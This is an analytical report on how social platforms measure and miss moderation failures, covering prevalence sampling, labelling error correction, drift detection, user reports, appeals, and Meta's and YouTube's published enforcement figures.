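Two kinds of labelling error affect prevalence, and for rare harms they are very unequal. Suppose the labeller recognises 90% of violating views (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones (its false positive rate). Then:

measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

| True prevalence | Violations correctly labelled | Innocent views wrongly labelled | Measured prevalence |
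|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.19% |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.10% | 0.28% |

A labeller that wrongly flags just one in every 1,000 views of non-violating content nearly doubles the measured prevalence. If the true prevalence doubles, the measured figure rises by only about 47%, because the false positives do not increase. A minimum detectable effect of 6% in the measured figure therefore corresponds to a true change of nearly 13%.

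Errors that change over time are worse. If an update to the language model raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, measured prevalence would rise from 0.19% to 0.24%, an increase of about 26%, even if what people saw hadn't changed. Such shifts are plausible because models differ a good deal. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues found that models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's (Claude Opus 4.6) to 4 points above it (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Human reviewers are also inconsistent, and a majority vote of three did noticeably better than one reviewer alone.

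If the error rates are known, a formula that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests removes the bias:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

For the first row of the table, this gives (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.1%, as it should.

But somebody has to measure the false positive rate, and false positives are also rare. Suppose experts check 10,000 innocent views and find that the labeller wrongly flagged ten. The rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The formula gives a true prevalence of 0.16% for the lower rate and 0.01% for the higher one. Estimating the rate to within 10% would take about 384,000 checked views, the same number that made the original measurement so expensive.

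Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the minimum detectable effect. In the example above, the false positive rate is more than half of measured prevalence, so the correction would apply. Staff estimate the error rates on a random part of the daily sample that people also label, because a convenient set of test posts might be easier or harder to label than the posts users see.

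Dobi and colleagues add that the labeller's false positives are rarely harmless posts. Most come close to breaking the rules, so a rise in them may still mean that the feed is getting worse. The correction can't account for violations that the human checkers also fail to recognise, or for a labeller that misses the same kinds of violation as the classifier it is checking.

### How a local failure disappears in the average

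Suppose that speakers of one language account for 1% of a platform's views, and that prevalence among them is average. They then account for 1% of violating views. For the global figure to rise by 5%, the platform needs extra violating views equal to 5% of the original total, all from this language. Its violating views must grow from 1% of that total to 6%, which is a sixfold increase. In general:

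required multiple = 1 + (detectable global rise ÷ the group's share of views)

| Group's share of all views | Increase needed to move the global figure by 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 6 times |
| 0.1% | 51 times |

These figures assume perfect labels. With the labelling errors from the previous example, the rate in the 1% language would have to rise almost twelvefold to be detected. If moderation in that language has been poor from the start, as the leaked documents suggest it was in Afghanistan, there would be no increase to detect.

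Separate estimates for each language, country or part of the app make such failures much easier to see. Comparing groups can also expose a blind spot that never changes. Pinterest makes these estimates from the same daily sample by recording where each sampled item's views came from. This avoids drawing a new sample, but each group can have very few labels.

Suppose Pinterest labels 100,000 items a day and the harm accounts for 0.1% of views. A language with 1% of views gets about 1,000 of the labels. If risk scores work well in that language and raise the number of violations in the sample tenfold, the sample contains about ten a day, enough to detect a rise of about half from one week to the next, rather than only a sixfold rise. If the scores don't work there, which is when a separate estimate is most needed, the sample contains about one violation a day, and only a rise to about three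 times the old level would be detectable.

A platform can pay for more labels, but it would need about 19 million effective labels (384,000 per language) to estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within 10% in each of 50 languages. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026), another paper on Pinterest's work, rejects separate labelling for every group in every experiment because it would be too expensive.

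Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. A team that checks 50 languages against ten rules every week makes 500 comparisons. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, about 25 of these will raise an alarm when nothing has changed, and somebody has to investigate them all. Cutting the rate to 0.1% leaves about one false alarm every two weeks, but the smallest change the team can reliably detect grows by nearly half. I expect most teams to compromise by watching a few large groups closely, which again leaves small languages monitored only through the overall average.

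### What Meta and YouTube publish

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% of views in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook, and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Meta describes this as an increase of 0.05%, meaning 0.05 percentage points. Relative to the earlier figures, the share of views rose by about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram.

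The longer trend is harder to interpret. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives a starting level of about 0.06% for violent content on Facebook before the company loosened its moderation in January 2025. The later figures come from Meta, as do the explanations:

| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the latest change |
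|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | About 0.06% | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training and workflow |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The prevalence Meta reported roughly tripled, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the increase users experienced. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the late 2025 rise to better-trained reviewers labelling the samples differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had given the same explanation for an earlier rise in violent content, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave it again for nudity on Instagram. This may well be true each time. If so, the earlier figures were too low, and people were seeing more violations than Meta had reported.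 Relabelling an old sample under the new procedure would show how much of the rise was real, but Meta's explanations don't include such a comparison.

Another break in the series is likely, because Meta announced in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed the fall in nudity on Facebook, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. A change in how Meta labels its samples could also produce a fall, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two causes.

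Meta samples content from the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but it leaves out private messages and doesn't check every part for every kind of violation. It labels samples in "multiple languages" but doesn't say which ones.

Meta's other main figure is precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta says precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. In the third quarter of 2025, the first with global figures, it reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta also said in 2025 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. For every 100 billion posts, 0.1% would be 100 million.

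Precision does not measure missed violations. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having reviewers check a sample of the content it acted on, so the sample excludes violating posts that the system left alone. Precision can rise while missed violations increase, as happened when the platform in the first section's example raised its threshold. If a fault switched off enforcement in half the world's languages, precision might not change, and it could even improve if those languages were harder to moderate.

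Quarterly averages also make short faults hard to see, much as global averages do with local ones. Meta disclosed that a bug in late 2025 had more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period". If wrongful removals doubled for three days, for example, the quarter's total would rise by only about 3%. Without Meta's note, outsiders would have had little chance of spotting the bug in the published numbers. They also wait longer for those numbers now that Meta publishes them twice a year.

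YouTube calls its version of prevalence the violative view rate. It was 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017, according to the NZ Herald, and 0.18% in the first quarter of 2021, according to Barnett. Barnett's conclusion gives about 0.01%, which contradicts his table and seems to be a slip. He judged the method statistically sound, but he had no access to YouTube's data or code and didn't assess the quality of its reviewers' decisions.

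The view rate leaves out spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. This omission is large because spam, deceptive practices and scams accounted for 84.5% of the channels YouTube removed between April and June 2026 (Raj, 2026, *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US*). YouTube also removed 11.15 million videos that quarter, compared with nearly 9.6 million in early 2021. The number could have risen because detection improved or because people uploaded more violating videos, and readers cannot tell which without the view rate.

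Some critics object to percentages altogether. Andre Oboler, chief executive of the Online Hate Prevention Institute, compares Meta's metric to measuring Mount Everest in light-years in the institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* He would rather count how often people see hate speech per 100,000 users per year. He has a point about scale, since a small percentage can still amount to many posts. For illustration, someone who sees 200 posts a day at a prevalence of 0.2% would see about 146 violating posts a year.

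Prevalence is an average, so it doesn't show how violating views are distributed among users. Suppose a million people each view 200 posts a day and prevalence is 0.1%, which makes 200,000 violating views. Those could be one view each for 200,000 people or a hundred each for 2,000 people, as might happen if the ranking software kept showing the same users violent videos. Prevalence is the same in both cases. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of users who see at least one violation, which would be 20% in the first case and 0.2% in the second. The second case would look better by that measure, so a platform would also need to count the heavily exposed users.

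Another reason a prevalence measurement of this kind might have missed the Facebook ranking fault of 2021–22 is that much of what the fault spread was misinformation that Facebook meant to demote but didn't necessarily ban. Views of a post that breaks no rule don't count as violating views. To catch a fault like that, the platform has to separately measure views of posts it meant to demote.

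## Monitoring the system between measurements

Prevalence estimates need labels, which take time and money. Between estimates, engineers can watch signals that software collects before anyone has labeled a post. Some of these signals change within minutes of a fault. The table shows which kinds of failure they can help detect.

| Signal | Software fault | Drift | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | Yes, if enforcement largely stops | Only if it is large | Rarely |
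| Inputs and scores | Yes, if it corrupts either | Only if posts look different | Rarely |
| Disagreement with a second model | Yes, if it affects the scores | Yes, if the second model keeps up | Yes, if the second model doesn't share it |
| Known test posts | Yes, in the parts they pass through | Only if someone updates the tests | Only if someone thought to test for it |
| Views of demoted posts | Yes, if demotion stops working | No | No |

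None of these signals can detect a system that works as its designers specified but still causes harm. Facebook's 2018 ranking change, for example, could have passed all of these checks.

### Why counting removals misleads

The easiest thing to count is what the system did. If removals drop by 90% overnight, enforcement has probably broken, but smaller failures barely affect the total. Suppose recall in the first section's table of errors falls from 90% to 80%:

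| | Recall of 90% | Recall of 80% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 4,500 | 4,000 | −11% |
| Wrongful actions | 4,975 | 4,975 | None |
| Total actions | 9,475 | 8,975 | −5% |
| Missed violations | 500 | 1,000 | +100% |

Missed violations double, but total actions fall by only about 5%, a drop that could easily happen on a quiet weekend. If violations become more common at the same time, the total may not fall at all. With 10,000 violating posts and a recall of 45%, the system would take about 9,450 actions, almost the same as before, but would miss 5,500 violations instead of 500.

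A fall in removals can also be deliberate. After Meta raised its thresholds in January 2025, it acted on 3.4 million hateful posts on Facebook in a quarter, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) disclosed that a bug had also reduced the company's actions against organised hate on Facebook that quarter. When removals are falling on purpose across many policies, it is easy to mistake a drop caused by a bug for an intended one.

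The share of removals that a platform makes "proactively", before any user reports the post, is no better a guide to missed violations. In 2021 Meta put this share at over 97% for hate speech, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. But internal estimates reported by The Wall Street Journal that year suggested that automated systems removed little of the hate speech on Facebook. According to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried part of the Journal's report, a senior engineer estimated in 2019 that the posts these systems removed accounted for only 2% of hate speech views. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3–5%, and at 0.6% for violations of the rules on violence and incitement.

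Both sets of figures could be right, because the proactive rate ignores violating posts that nobody caught. It also depends on how much users report. Suppose classifiers remove 4,000 hateful posts and user reports lead to the removal of another 100. The proactive rate is about 98%. If reports had led to 1,000 removals instead, the platform would have removed more hate speech, but its proactive rate would have been 80%. The reverse seems to have happened at Facebook. The documents showed that it had cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced complaints, which made its AI look more successful than it was.

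Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity work, replied that removals were only one of the company's tools and that prevalence had fallen to 0.05% of views. His point is fair, because the internal estimates didn't count demotion. They may also undervalue quick removals, since a post deleted within seconds gets hardly any views. But he conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

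The rate can change even when detection doesn't. Meta's *Proactive rate* gives the example of spammers sharing 10 million posts with the same link. If the software catches the link before any user reports it, the rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* describes a change in the definition that had only a minor effect on the figures. A removal no longer counts as proactive if a user reports the post before Meta acts, even if software detected it first.

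### Watching inputs and scores

Engineers can also check the data going into a classifier and the scores coming out. Uber, for example, uses a system called Hue to track its models' scores, count missing input values and test for drift. In high-risk cases the system can stop a new model from going live until engineers resolve the problem. Meta (2024) describes similar monitoring of the training data, inputs and models behind its ad ranking. Ad ranking is easier to monitor than content moderation in one respect, because Meta soon finds out whether somebody clicked on an ad, while nobody finds out automatically whether a post was hateful.

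Input checks are most useful against software faults, whose effects can continue after the fault is fixed. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Facebook app release with broken audio. The data about sound are wrong, so the feed's ranking model performs worse. If engineers retrain the model on those data, it performs badly again once the audio works. Testing the retrained model on data held back from training may not reveal the problem, because the held-back data probably contain the same errors.

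To detect drift, engineers usually compare recent posts with posts from a period when the classifier worked well. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested the main methods on images. One method was to train another model to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than chance, the images have changed. The best method overall compared the existing classifier's scores for old and new images, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap, at any score, between the share of old images below that score and the share of new ones.

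Across a range of artificial changes, this method raised an alarm 47% of the time with 100 new images and 79% of the time with 10,000. For small changes, it raised an alarm only 54% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

Moderation failures can be much smaller. When recall falls from 90% to 80% in our table, 500 posts in a million drop below the threshold, a change of 0.05 percentage points. The test would need about 15 million posts from each period to distinguish a change that small from chance. A large platform has that many posts, but with such large samples the test will also detect changes caused by weekends, holidays and football matches.

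Rabanser and colleagues' method also raised an alarm about a harmless change. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the sixes in the test images were drawn slightly differently from those in the training images, but this made no significant difference to the classifier. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, the researchers labelled the new images that looked least like the old ones and checked the classifier on those. They had to label only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. This check would probably work less well against drug sellers, who choose code words because they look ordinary.

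### The limit of monitoring without labels

Suppose drug sellers start using a leaf emoji that gardeners already use, while some gardeners stop using it. If the posts look the same and there are as many as before, the classifier's inputs and scores don't change. Only the correct labels change, so no test of the inputs alone could detect it.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. A platform may know everything about old posts and their correct labels, p(x, y), and everything about the content of new posts, p(x), where x is a post and y is its correct label. The classifier's accuracy on new posts also depends on p(y | x), the probability that a post with that content breaks the rule. Without assumptions about the classifier, the platform can calculate the new accuracy only if its assumptions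 about how new posts differ from old ones leave just one possible p(y | x) for the new posts.

The limit also matters when the inputs visibly change. Suppose the number of flagged posts in our table doubles from 9,475 to 18,950, while the total stays at a million. Here are three explanations that fit:

| What happened | Correct actions | Wrongful actions | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-looking posts became more common, but the same share of them break the rule | 9,000 | 9,950 | 495 |
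| Violations became more common, but recall and the false positive rate stayed the same | 14,030 | 4,920 | 1,560 |
| Users began quoting an innocent song lyric that the classifier mistakes for hate speech | 4,500 | 14,450 | 500 |

The number of flags is the same in every row, but the platform should respond differently. In the second case it probably needs more reviewers, and in the third it needs to repair the classifier. Analysts can use a statistical method to choose between these explanations only if they assume one of them, so Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method works for every kind of change.

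Average thresholded confidence assumes that a classifier's confidence remains a good guide to its accuracy. If the classifier labels 90% of a labelled sample correctly, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed. If only 84% of new examples exceed that level, it estimates the new accuracy at 84%. On standard datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if the classifier confidently treats a coded drug advertisement as harmless, the method counts this as a correct decision.

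Work from 2025–26 still relies on assumptions about what changes and why. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods assume the link between content and label is stable, and that researchers have mostly assumed they know where a change comes from. On a real platform, the mix of users could shift in the same week as a data fault, making it hard to tell their effects apart.

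Some of the results would be less useful for moderation than they sound. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), most estimates of a radar detector's error rate were within ten percentage points of the true value. But violating posts make up only 0.5% of our table. If the classifier stopped catching any of them, its overall error rate would rise by less than half a percentage point, so an estimate with a ten-point margin could not detect this failure.

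*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a method, D3M, that aims to raise an alarm only when a change in the data makes the model worse. D3M generates many plausible variants of a model's predictions and records the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the main model. Repeating this on ordinary data gives a normal range. D3M raises an alarm if the rate for new data is in, say, the top 5% of that range, so unchanged data should cause a false alarm about one time in 20. In tests on images and medical data, it gave few false alarms when the data changed harmlessly. Its guarantees again depend on assumptions about the change, and variants of one model may all miss the same new slang.

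For a platform, how soon an alarm comes matters as much as whether it comes at all. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats monitoring as a test that continues until the model's error rises too far above its normal level. It defines the average time to alarm as the expected wait for an alarm when there is a harmful change, which is close to what this report calls time to detection.

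### Comparing two models

A platform can also run a separately built model on the same posts as its main classifier and track how often the two disagree. If the main classifier develops a serious fault, disagreement should rise at once. If the second model can process a language that the main classifier can't, the comparison may even reveal that gap.

However, the second model may be the one that is wrong. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used the language model Haiku to label about 1.25 million news-site comments that people had already rated. Haiku flagged 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the others. Because toxic comments were fairly rare, these figures imply that nearly four in five of its flags were on comments that people had not judged toxic. Anyone who investigated every disagreement with a model like this would spend most of their time on its mistakes. A sudden change in the rate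 of disagreement is more useful, though it doesn't show which model changed.

### Test posts and checks on demotion

Engineers can avoid the labelling problem by regularly sending the system the same set of posts, whose correct labels they already know. Sampling error then can't explain a change in the results. If a test post that the system removed yesterday stays up today, something in the system has probably changed.

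*HateCheck* (2020) introduced a well-known set of such posts for hate speech classifiers, with 3,728 examples in 29 tests, including posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Every model in the study had serious weaknesses, and models tended to be too sensitive to particular words. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) reports that Perspective, a widely used classifier, handled 90% of the hateful examples correctly but only 48% of the non-hateful ones.

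Passing the tests proves less than failing them because, as *Learning from the Worst* notes, a good result shows that a model lacks particular weaknesses, not that it is strong in general. The tests also have gaps. *HateDay* (2024) evaluated models in eight languages but could use HateCheck for only six, because HateCheck had no Indonesian or Turkish version. If nobody adds new slang to a test set, a classifier can keep passing while it misses more and more real posts.

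Testing the classifier alone also leaves out the enforcement system, so test posts need to go through the whole process. Facebook built something close to this. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a simulation in which bots use test accounts on Facebook's real code, isolated from real users. One bot might learn to find targets for a scam while others behave like potential victims, so engineers can test whether a change makes scamming harder. Ahlgren and colleagues found that up to 25% of the most damaging bugs in the live product arose from interactions between users, which ordinary tests of a single user tend to miss. But the bots bypass the app's interface, and a test post seen only by bots can't show how many people would see a real one.

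Software can check demotion on real posts by recording each post's ranking score before and after the multiplier. In the first section's example, a score of 12 should become 6. If it stays at 12, demotion has failed, and engineers could find out within minutes. But a later step in the ranking code might move the post back up, so they also need to check how many views demoted posts get.

This check needs relatively few posts, even though views vary widely. Engineers can compare posts that scored just above the demotion threshold with posts just below it, which should be similar apart from the demotion. Suppose, for illustration, that demotion halves a post's views and that views commonly differ from the typical figure by a factor of about seven in either direction. About 130 posts in each group would then usually be enough to show that demotion was working. To detect a 30% rise in the views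 of demoted posts, engineers would need about 900 posts from before the rise and 900 from after it.

A large platform could collect that many in a day. During the Facebook ranking fault, a check like this might have shown engineers much sooner that demotion was what had failed, but only if it covered posts demoted because of fact-checkers' decisions. A check on posts near a hate speech threshold would have found nothing.

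### Posts that nobody labels

Reviewers mostly label posts that a classifier has flagged or a user has reported. Posts that the classifier misses are therefore unlikely to enter later training or test sets, a problem known as selective labelling.

A test set built only from posts that the classifier caught or users reported can make recall look much better than it is. Suppose 5,000 posts violate the rules and users report 10% of the violations the classifier misses. At a true recall of 90%, the test set contains 4,500 caught posts and 50 missed ones, so measured recall is 4,500 out of 4,550, or 98.9%. If true recall falls to 80%, the set contains 4,000 caught posts and 100 missed ones, and measured recall falls only 1.3 points, to 97.6%.

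Retraining can make matters worse. If engineers treat unflagged posts as examples of harmless content, they train the next version to ignore the same violations. Even if they leave those posts out, the new version gets few examples of the violations the old one missed.

The remedy is to label some posts regardless of their scores. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* checked 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and 1,000 random ones. The researchers agreed with 83.7% of the service's labels, but they estimated from the random posts that its recall was only 22.2%. The recall figure must be rough, because 1,000 random posts contain few harmful ones. Still, checking only the labelled posts would not have shown that the service was missing most of the posts it should have labelled.

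Finding rare violations in random samples requires labeling many posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reduces this work by using the 1,000 unmoderated posts most similar in meaning to posts that Bluesky had moderated. This sample should include many borderline posts, but it will miss violations unlike any that Bluesky has caught before. The researchers therefore also drew 1,000 posts at random. A platform that already labels random views to measure prevalence can use those labels to test its classifiers too.

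### Too many alarms

A platform could watch all these signals for every rule, language and part of the app, but false alarms would pile up, as they do with separate prevalence estimates. If engineers test 200 independent metrics every day at a 1% false-alarm rate, they can expect:

200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day

That is about 730 false alarms a year. If one real fault a month also sets off an alarm, there would be roughly 60 false alarms for every real one. After a few weeks, most people would stop checking the alarms carefully.

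Shankar and colleagues describe an alert at Meta that went off when the share of usable values in an input fell by more than 30%. A model can have tens of thousands of inputs, many of which matter little to its accuracy, and the alerts were wrong so often that engineers silenced them. Some adjusted the thresholds by hand, which helped but took a lot of effort, and the engineers eventually abandoned the method.

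Real metrics are also strongly correlated, so one bug can set off dozens of alarms at once. The replacement, GATE, groups related inputs and monitors each group over time. In a case study with Instagram data, its alerts were on average 2.1 times as precise as those of an earlier method.

A simpler solution is to wait for the same metric to raise an alarm two days in a row. If each day's random errors are independent, this reduces false alarms from two a day to about one every 50 days. But real faults take longer to confirm. If a fault has a 50% chance of setting off the alarm on any given day, the average wait rises from two days to six.

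## What user reports, appeals and surveys reveal

Users look at the feed all day, so they may notice faults that automated alerts miss. They can report other people's posts and appeal decisions about their own posts. Some platforms also survey them about bad experiences.

### How a violating view becomes a report

Before anyone reports a post, they have to look at it, recognise a problem, mind enough to act, find the reporting tool and believe that using it is worth the trouble. Suppose a fault adds 100,000 violating views in a day, each by a different person. With these illustrative shares, one viewer in 1,000 reports what they saw:

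| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the post properly | 50% | 50,000 |
| Recognises a problem | 20% | 10,000 |
| Minds enough to act | 50% | 5,000 |
| Finds the reporting tool | 10% | 500 |
| Believes it works and sends the report | 20% | 100 |

The share of viewers who report a violation depends on the harm. Almost everyone recognises a video of a killing, but people who believe a false health claim see nothing to report. If only 1% of viewers recognised the problem, the same fault would produce five reports. Other violations go unreported because the viewers like them. Someone who follows an account for its racist jokes, or buys drugs through it, doesn't want the platform to remove the account. Ranking software makes this worse because it tends to show posts to the people most likely to enjoy them. Some harms are never reported because users don't connect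 them with the feed.

The número of reports a platform receives depends heavily on the design of its reporting tool. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, describes one redesign at Facebook, where Bejar ran user-safety engineering until 2015. At first, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds who started reporting bullying or harassment finished the questions. After his team rewrote the questions with teenagers' help, 82% did. The later version also covered more kinds of problem, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a platform can multiply its completed reports, and presumably reduce them just as easily, without any change in the feed. Bejar testified that in September 2023 neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way to flag an Instagram conversation as an unwanted sexual advance.

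In October 2025, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram under the Digital Services Act, which it enforces against the largest platforms. It found that both put unnecessary steps in the way of people reporting illegal content and used "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users. Meta disputed the findings, which don't settle the case.

Users also have reasons to doubt that reporting works. In 2023 Facebook was still telling some of them that "we weren't able to review your report this time", a message it introduced in March 2020 when the pandemic left it short of moderators, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole*. Meta declined to say how many reports were never reviewed by a person. When the Axios reporter flagged several anti-transgender comments, Facebook removed none of them. It took down all but three after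 the reporter contacted its press office.

The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's lawsuit, *DLCA v Meta Complaint* (2025), cites an internal document from 2023, which estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them. Meta allegedly ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. If that is right, more detection wouldn't have helped, because users had already reported the fraud and Meta failed to act on nearly all of their reports.

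### A hundred reports in a million

Suppose the platform in the example normally receives a million reports a day. Even if people reported independently and nothing else changed, the daily total would vary by about 1,000 (the square root of a million), so nobody would notice another 100. To add three times that variation, the fault would have to produce 3,000 extra reports, which at one report per 1,000 views means three million violating views in a day. Real totals vary more because of weekends and news events.

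Sorting the reports makes the fault easier to see. Suppose all 100 are about scams in one language. If the platform normally gets 400 such reports a day, the count usually varies by only about 20, so the jump is obvious. But sorting relies on users choosing the right category, and Bejar complained that they often have to misdescribe what happened because the menus are too narrow.

Most reports also concern posts that break no rule. According to Bejar, Facebook knew by 2015 that this was true of well over 90% of the issues people reported. In half the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to his team. A photograph of a party, for instance, can be very painful for someone who wasn't invited. Such a report doesn't help moderators find violations, but it may accurately describe the person's distress.

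Other reports are dishonest. If 500 people agree to report a journalist's post, they generate as many reports as 500,000 violating views would in the example. Platforms can give less weight to reports from people whose earlier reports were unfounded, and the Digital Services Act requires them to suspend, after a warning, the processing of notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. But discounting every sudden burst of reports would be risky, because a real flood of violent videos would also cause one, so somebody has to look at the posts to tell the two apart.

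Even without the mistaken and dishonest ones, user reports don't reliably show how common harmful content is. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, though they don't give the size of the correlation. They mention under-reporting, users who want the content, and categories too rare to generate enough reports. A platform therefore can't treat a fall in reports as evidence that its feed has improved.

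Reports are still useful because they can reveal things that sampling can't. A random sample of views would almost certainly miss a single post threatening one person, but that person may report it within minutes.

### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of it on Facebook. According to a company statement carried by the Australian broadcaster SBS, people viewed the video fewer than 200 times while it was live, and none of them reported it. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. Police seem to have alerted Facebook more effectively than users did. Facebook said it took the video down "within minutes" of hearing from police, according to Associated Press' *New Zealand shooting*.

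In *Why Facebook didn't block live New Zealand shooting video*, Chan and Jesdanun (2019) asked why so many people had watched the video without saying anything. This may be partly because somebody had posted the link on 8chan, an anonymous message board. Viewers who came from there had chosen to watch, and some may have approved.

But the lack of reports would not be very surprising even with an ordinary audience. At one report per 1,000 views, there is about an 82% chance that 200 views produce no reports. People are surely more likely to report a massacre than a typical violation, but even at one report per 100 views, the chance of no reports is 13%. User reports are a weak defence against terrible content that few people see. Detection took 29 minutes, which is very short compared with the other failures in this report but longer than the broadcast.

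### What an overturn rate measures

Appeals are the equivalent of reports for wrongful actions. They reveal little about wrongful demotion because authors often don't notice it. Many authors don't appeal even after a wrongful removal, because they expect to lose or the post no longer matters.

Platforms often publish an overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed. It looks like an error rate, but it depends heavily on who appeals and how good the second review is. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 900 of the removals are wrong, about the rate Meta reports for Facebook. A fifth of the wronged authors appeal, and reviewers never restore a post that broke the rules (illustrative figures):

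| Rule-breakers who appeal | Second review | Appeals | Successful appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Corrects every mistake | 362 | 180 | 50% |
| 10% | Corrects every mistake | 1,090 | 180 | 17% |
| 2% | Repeats half the mistakes | 362 | 90 | 25% |

In every row, 9% of the removals were wrong. A platform could halve its overturn rate by making its second reviewers worse. Dividing successful appeals by all removals gives 1.8% or 0.9%, which is a minimum for the error rate if the reversals were correct.

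The Digital Services Act provides for dispute bodies outside the platforms. They receive an even less typical group of cases, from people determined enough to take a complaint beyond the platform. If such a body often overturns a platform's decisions, the platform is making mistakes, but the reversals don't show how common mistakes are among all its decisions.

Changes in the overturn rate are more useful than its level. If successful appeals in one language jump from 20% to 60% overnight, engineers have good reason to look for a new fault. This works only if users can appeal properly and get a quick answer. In its preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, the Commission said users did not seem able to explain their appeals or attach evidence.

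### The account bans of 2025–26

A wrongful ban can also take away the victim's means of complaining about it. In 2025 and 2026, many Facebook and Instagram users said this had happened to them. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) summarises more than 750 public comments on the Meta board's first case about a permanent ban, which it decided on 4 June 2026. Many people said Meta had banned them for posting child sexual exploitation content when they had never posted anything like it. Many said that they couldn't appeal or never received an explanation, and that software seemed to have decided even the appeals. Some had opened a second account to pay for Meta's support service, and Meta banned some of those accounts too, because banned users may not open another.

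The comments are good evidence that the complaints process fails people, since so many independent accounts describe the same dead ends. They can't establish how many of the bans were wrong, because the commenters chose to write in and a person whom Meta had rightly banned might write much the same thing. The Board can't hear their cases, because its rules don't yet let users appeal to it when they lose an account. It could consider this ban only because Meta referred it.

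The ban in that case was correct. The account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed these threats only after she complained to employees she knew. It removed a sexual insult after her first complaint, but identified the threats and banned the account only after her second. Meta had already restricted the account ten times in the previous year, but the restrictions only stopped the user from broadcasting live. The Board noted that a victim without such connections would have had no recourse. The Axios reporter also found that knowing the right people worked better than the reporting tool.

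The Board also criticised Meta's rules. Meta told users on one page that they might face a 30-day restriction after five strikes, and on another that it would take ten. Such contradictions make it hard for users to tell whether a penalty is a mistake. The Oversight Board's shorter account, *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, also criticises the lack of transparency in Meta's two routes to a ban, one for accumulated strikes and one for a single extreme violation.

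Because this was a pilot case, the Board set out principles for the whole industry instead of making formal recommendations. They include detailed reasons for each ban, a dashboard where users can follow their appeals, and human review of borderline cases. The Board also asked for detailed public reporting on bans, the measure that would help outsiders most. Meta welcomed the decision and pointed out that the Board had upheld the ban, according to *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026).

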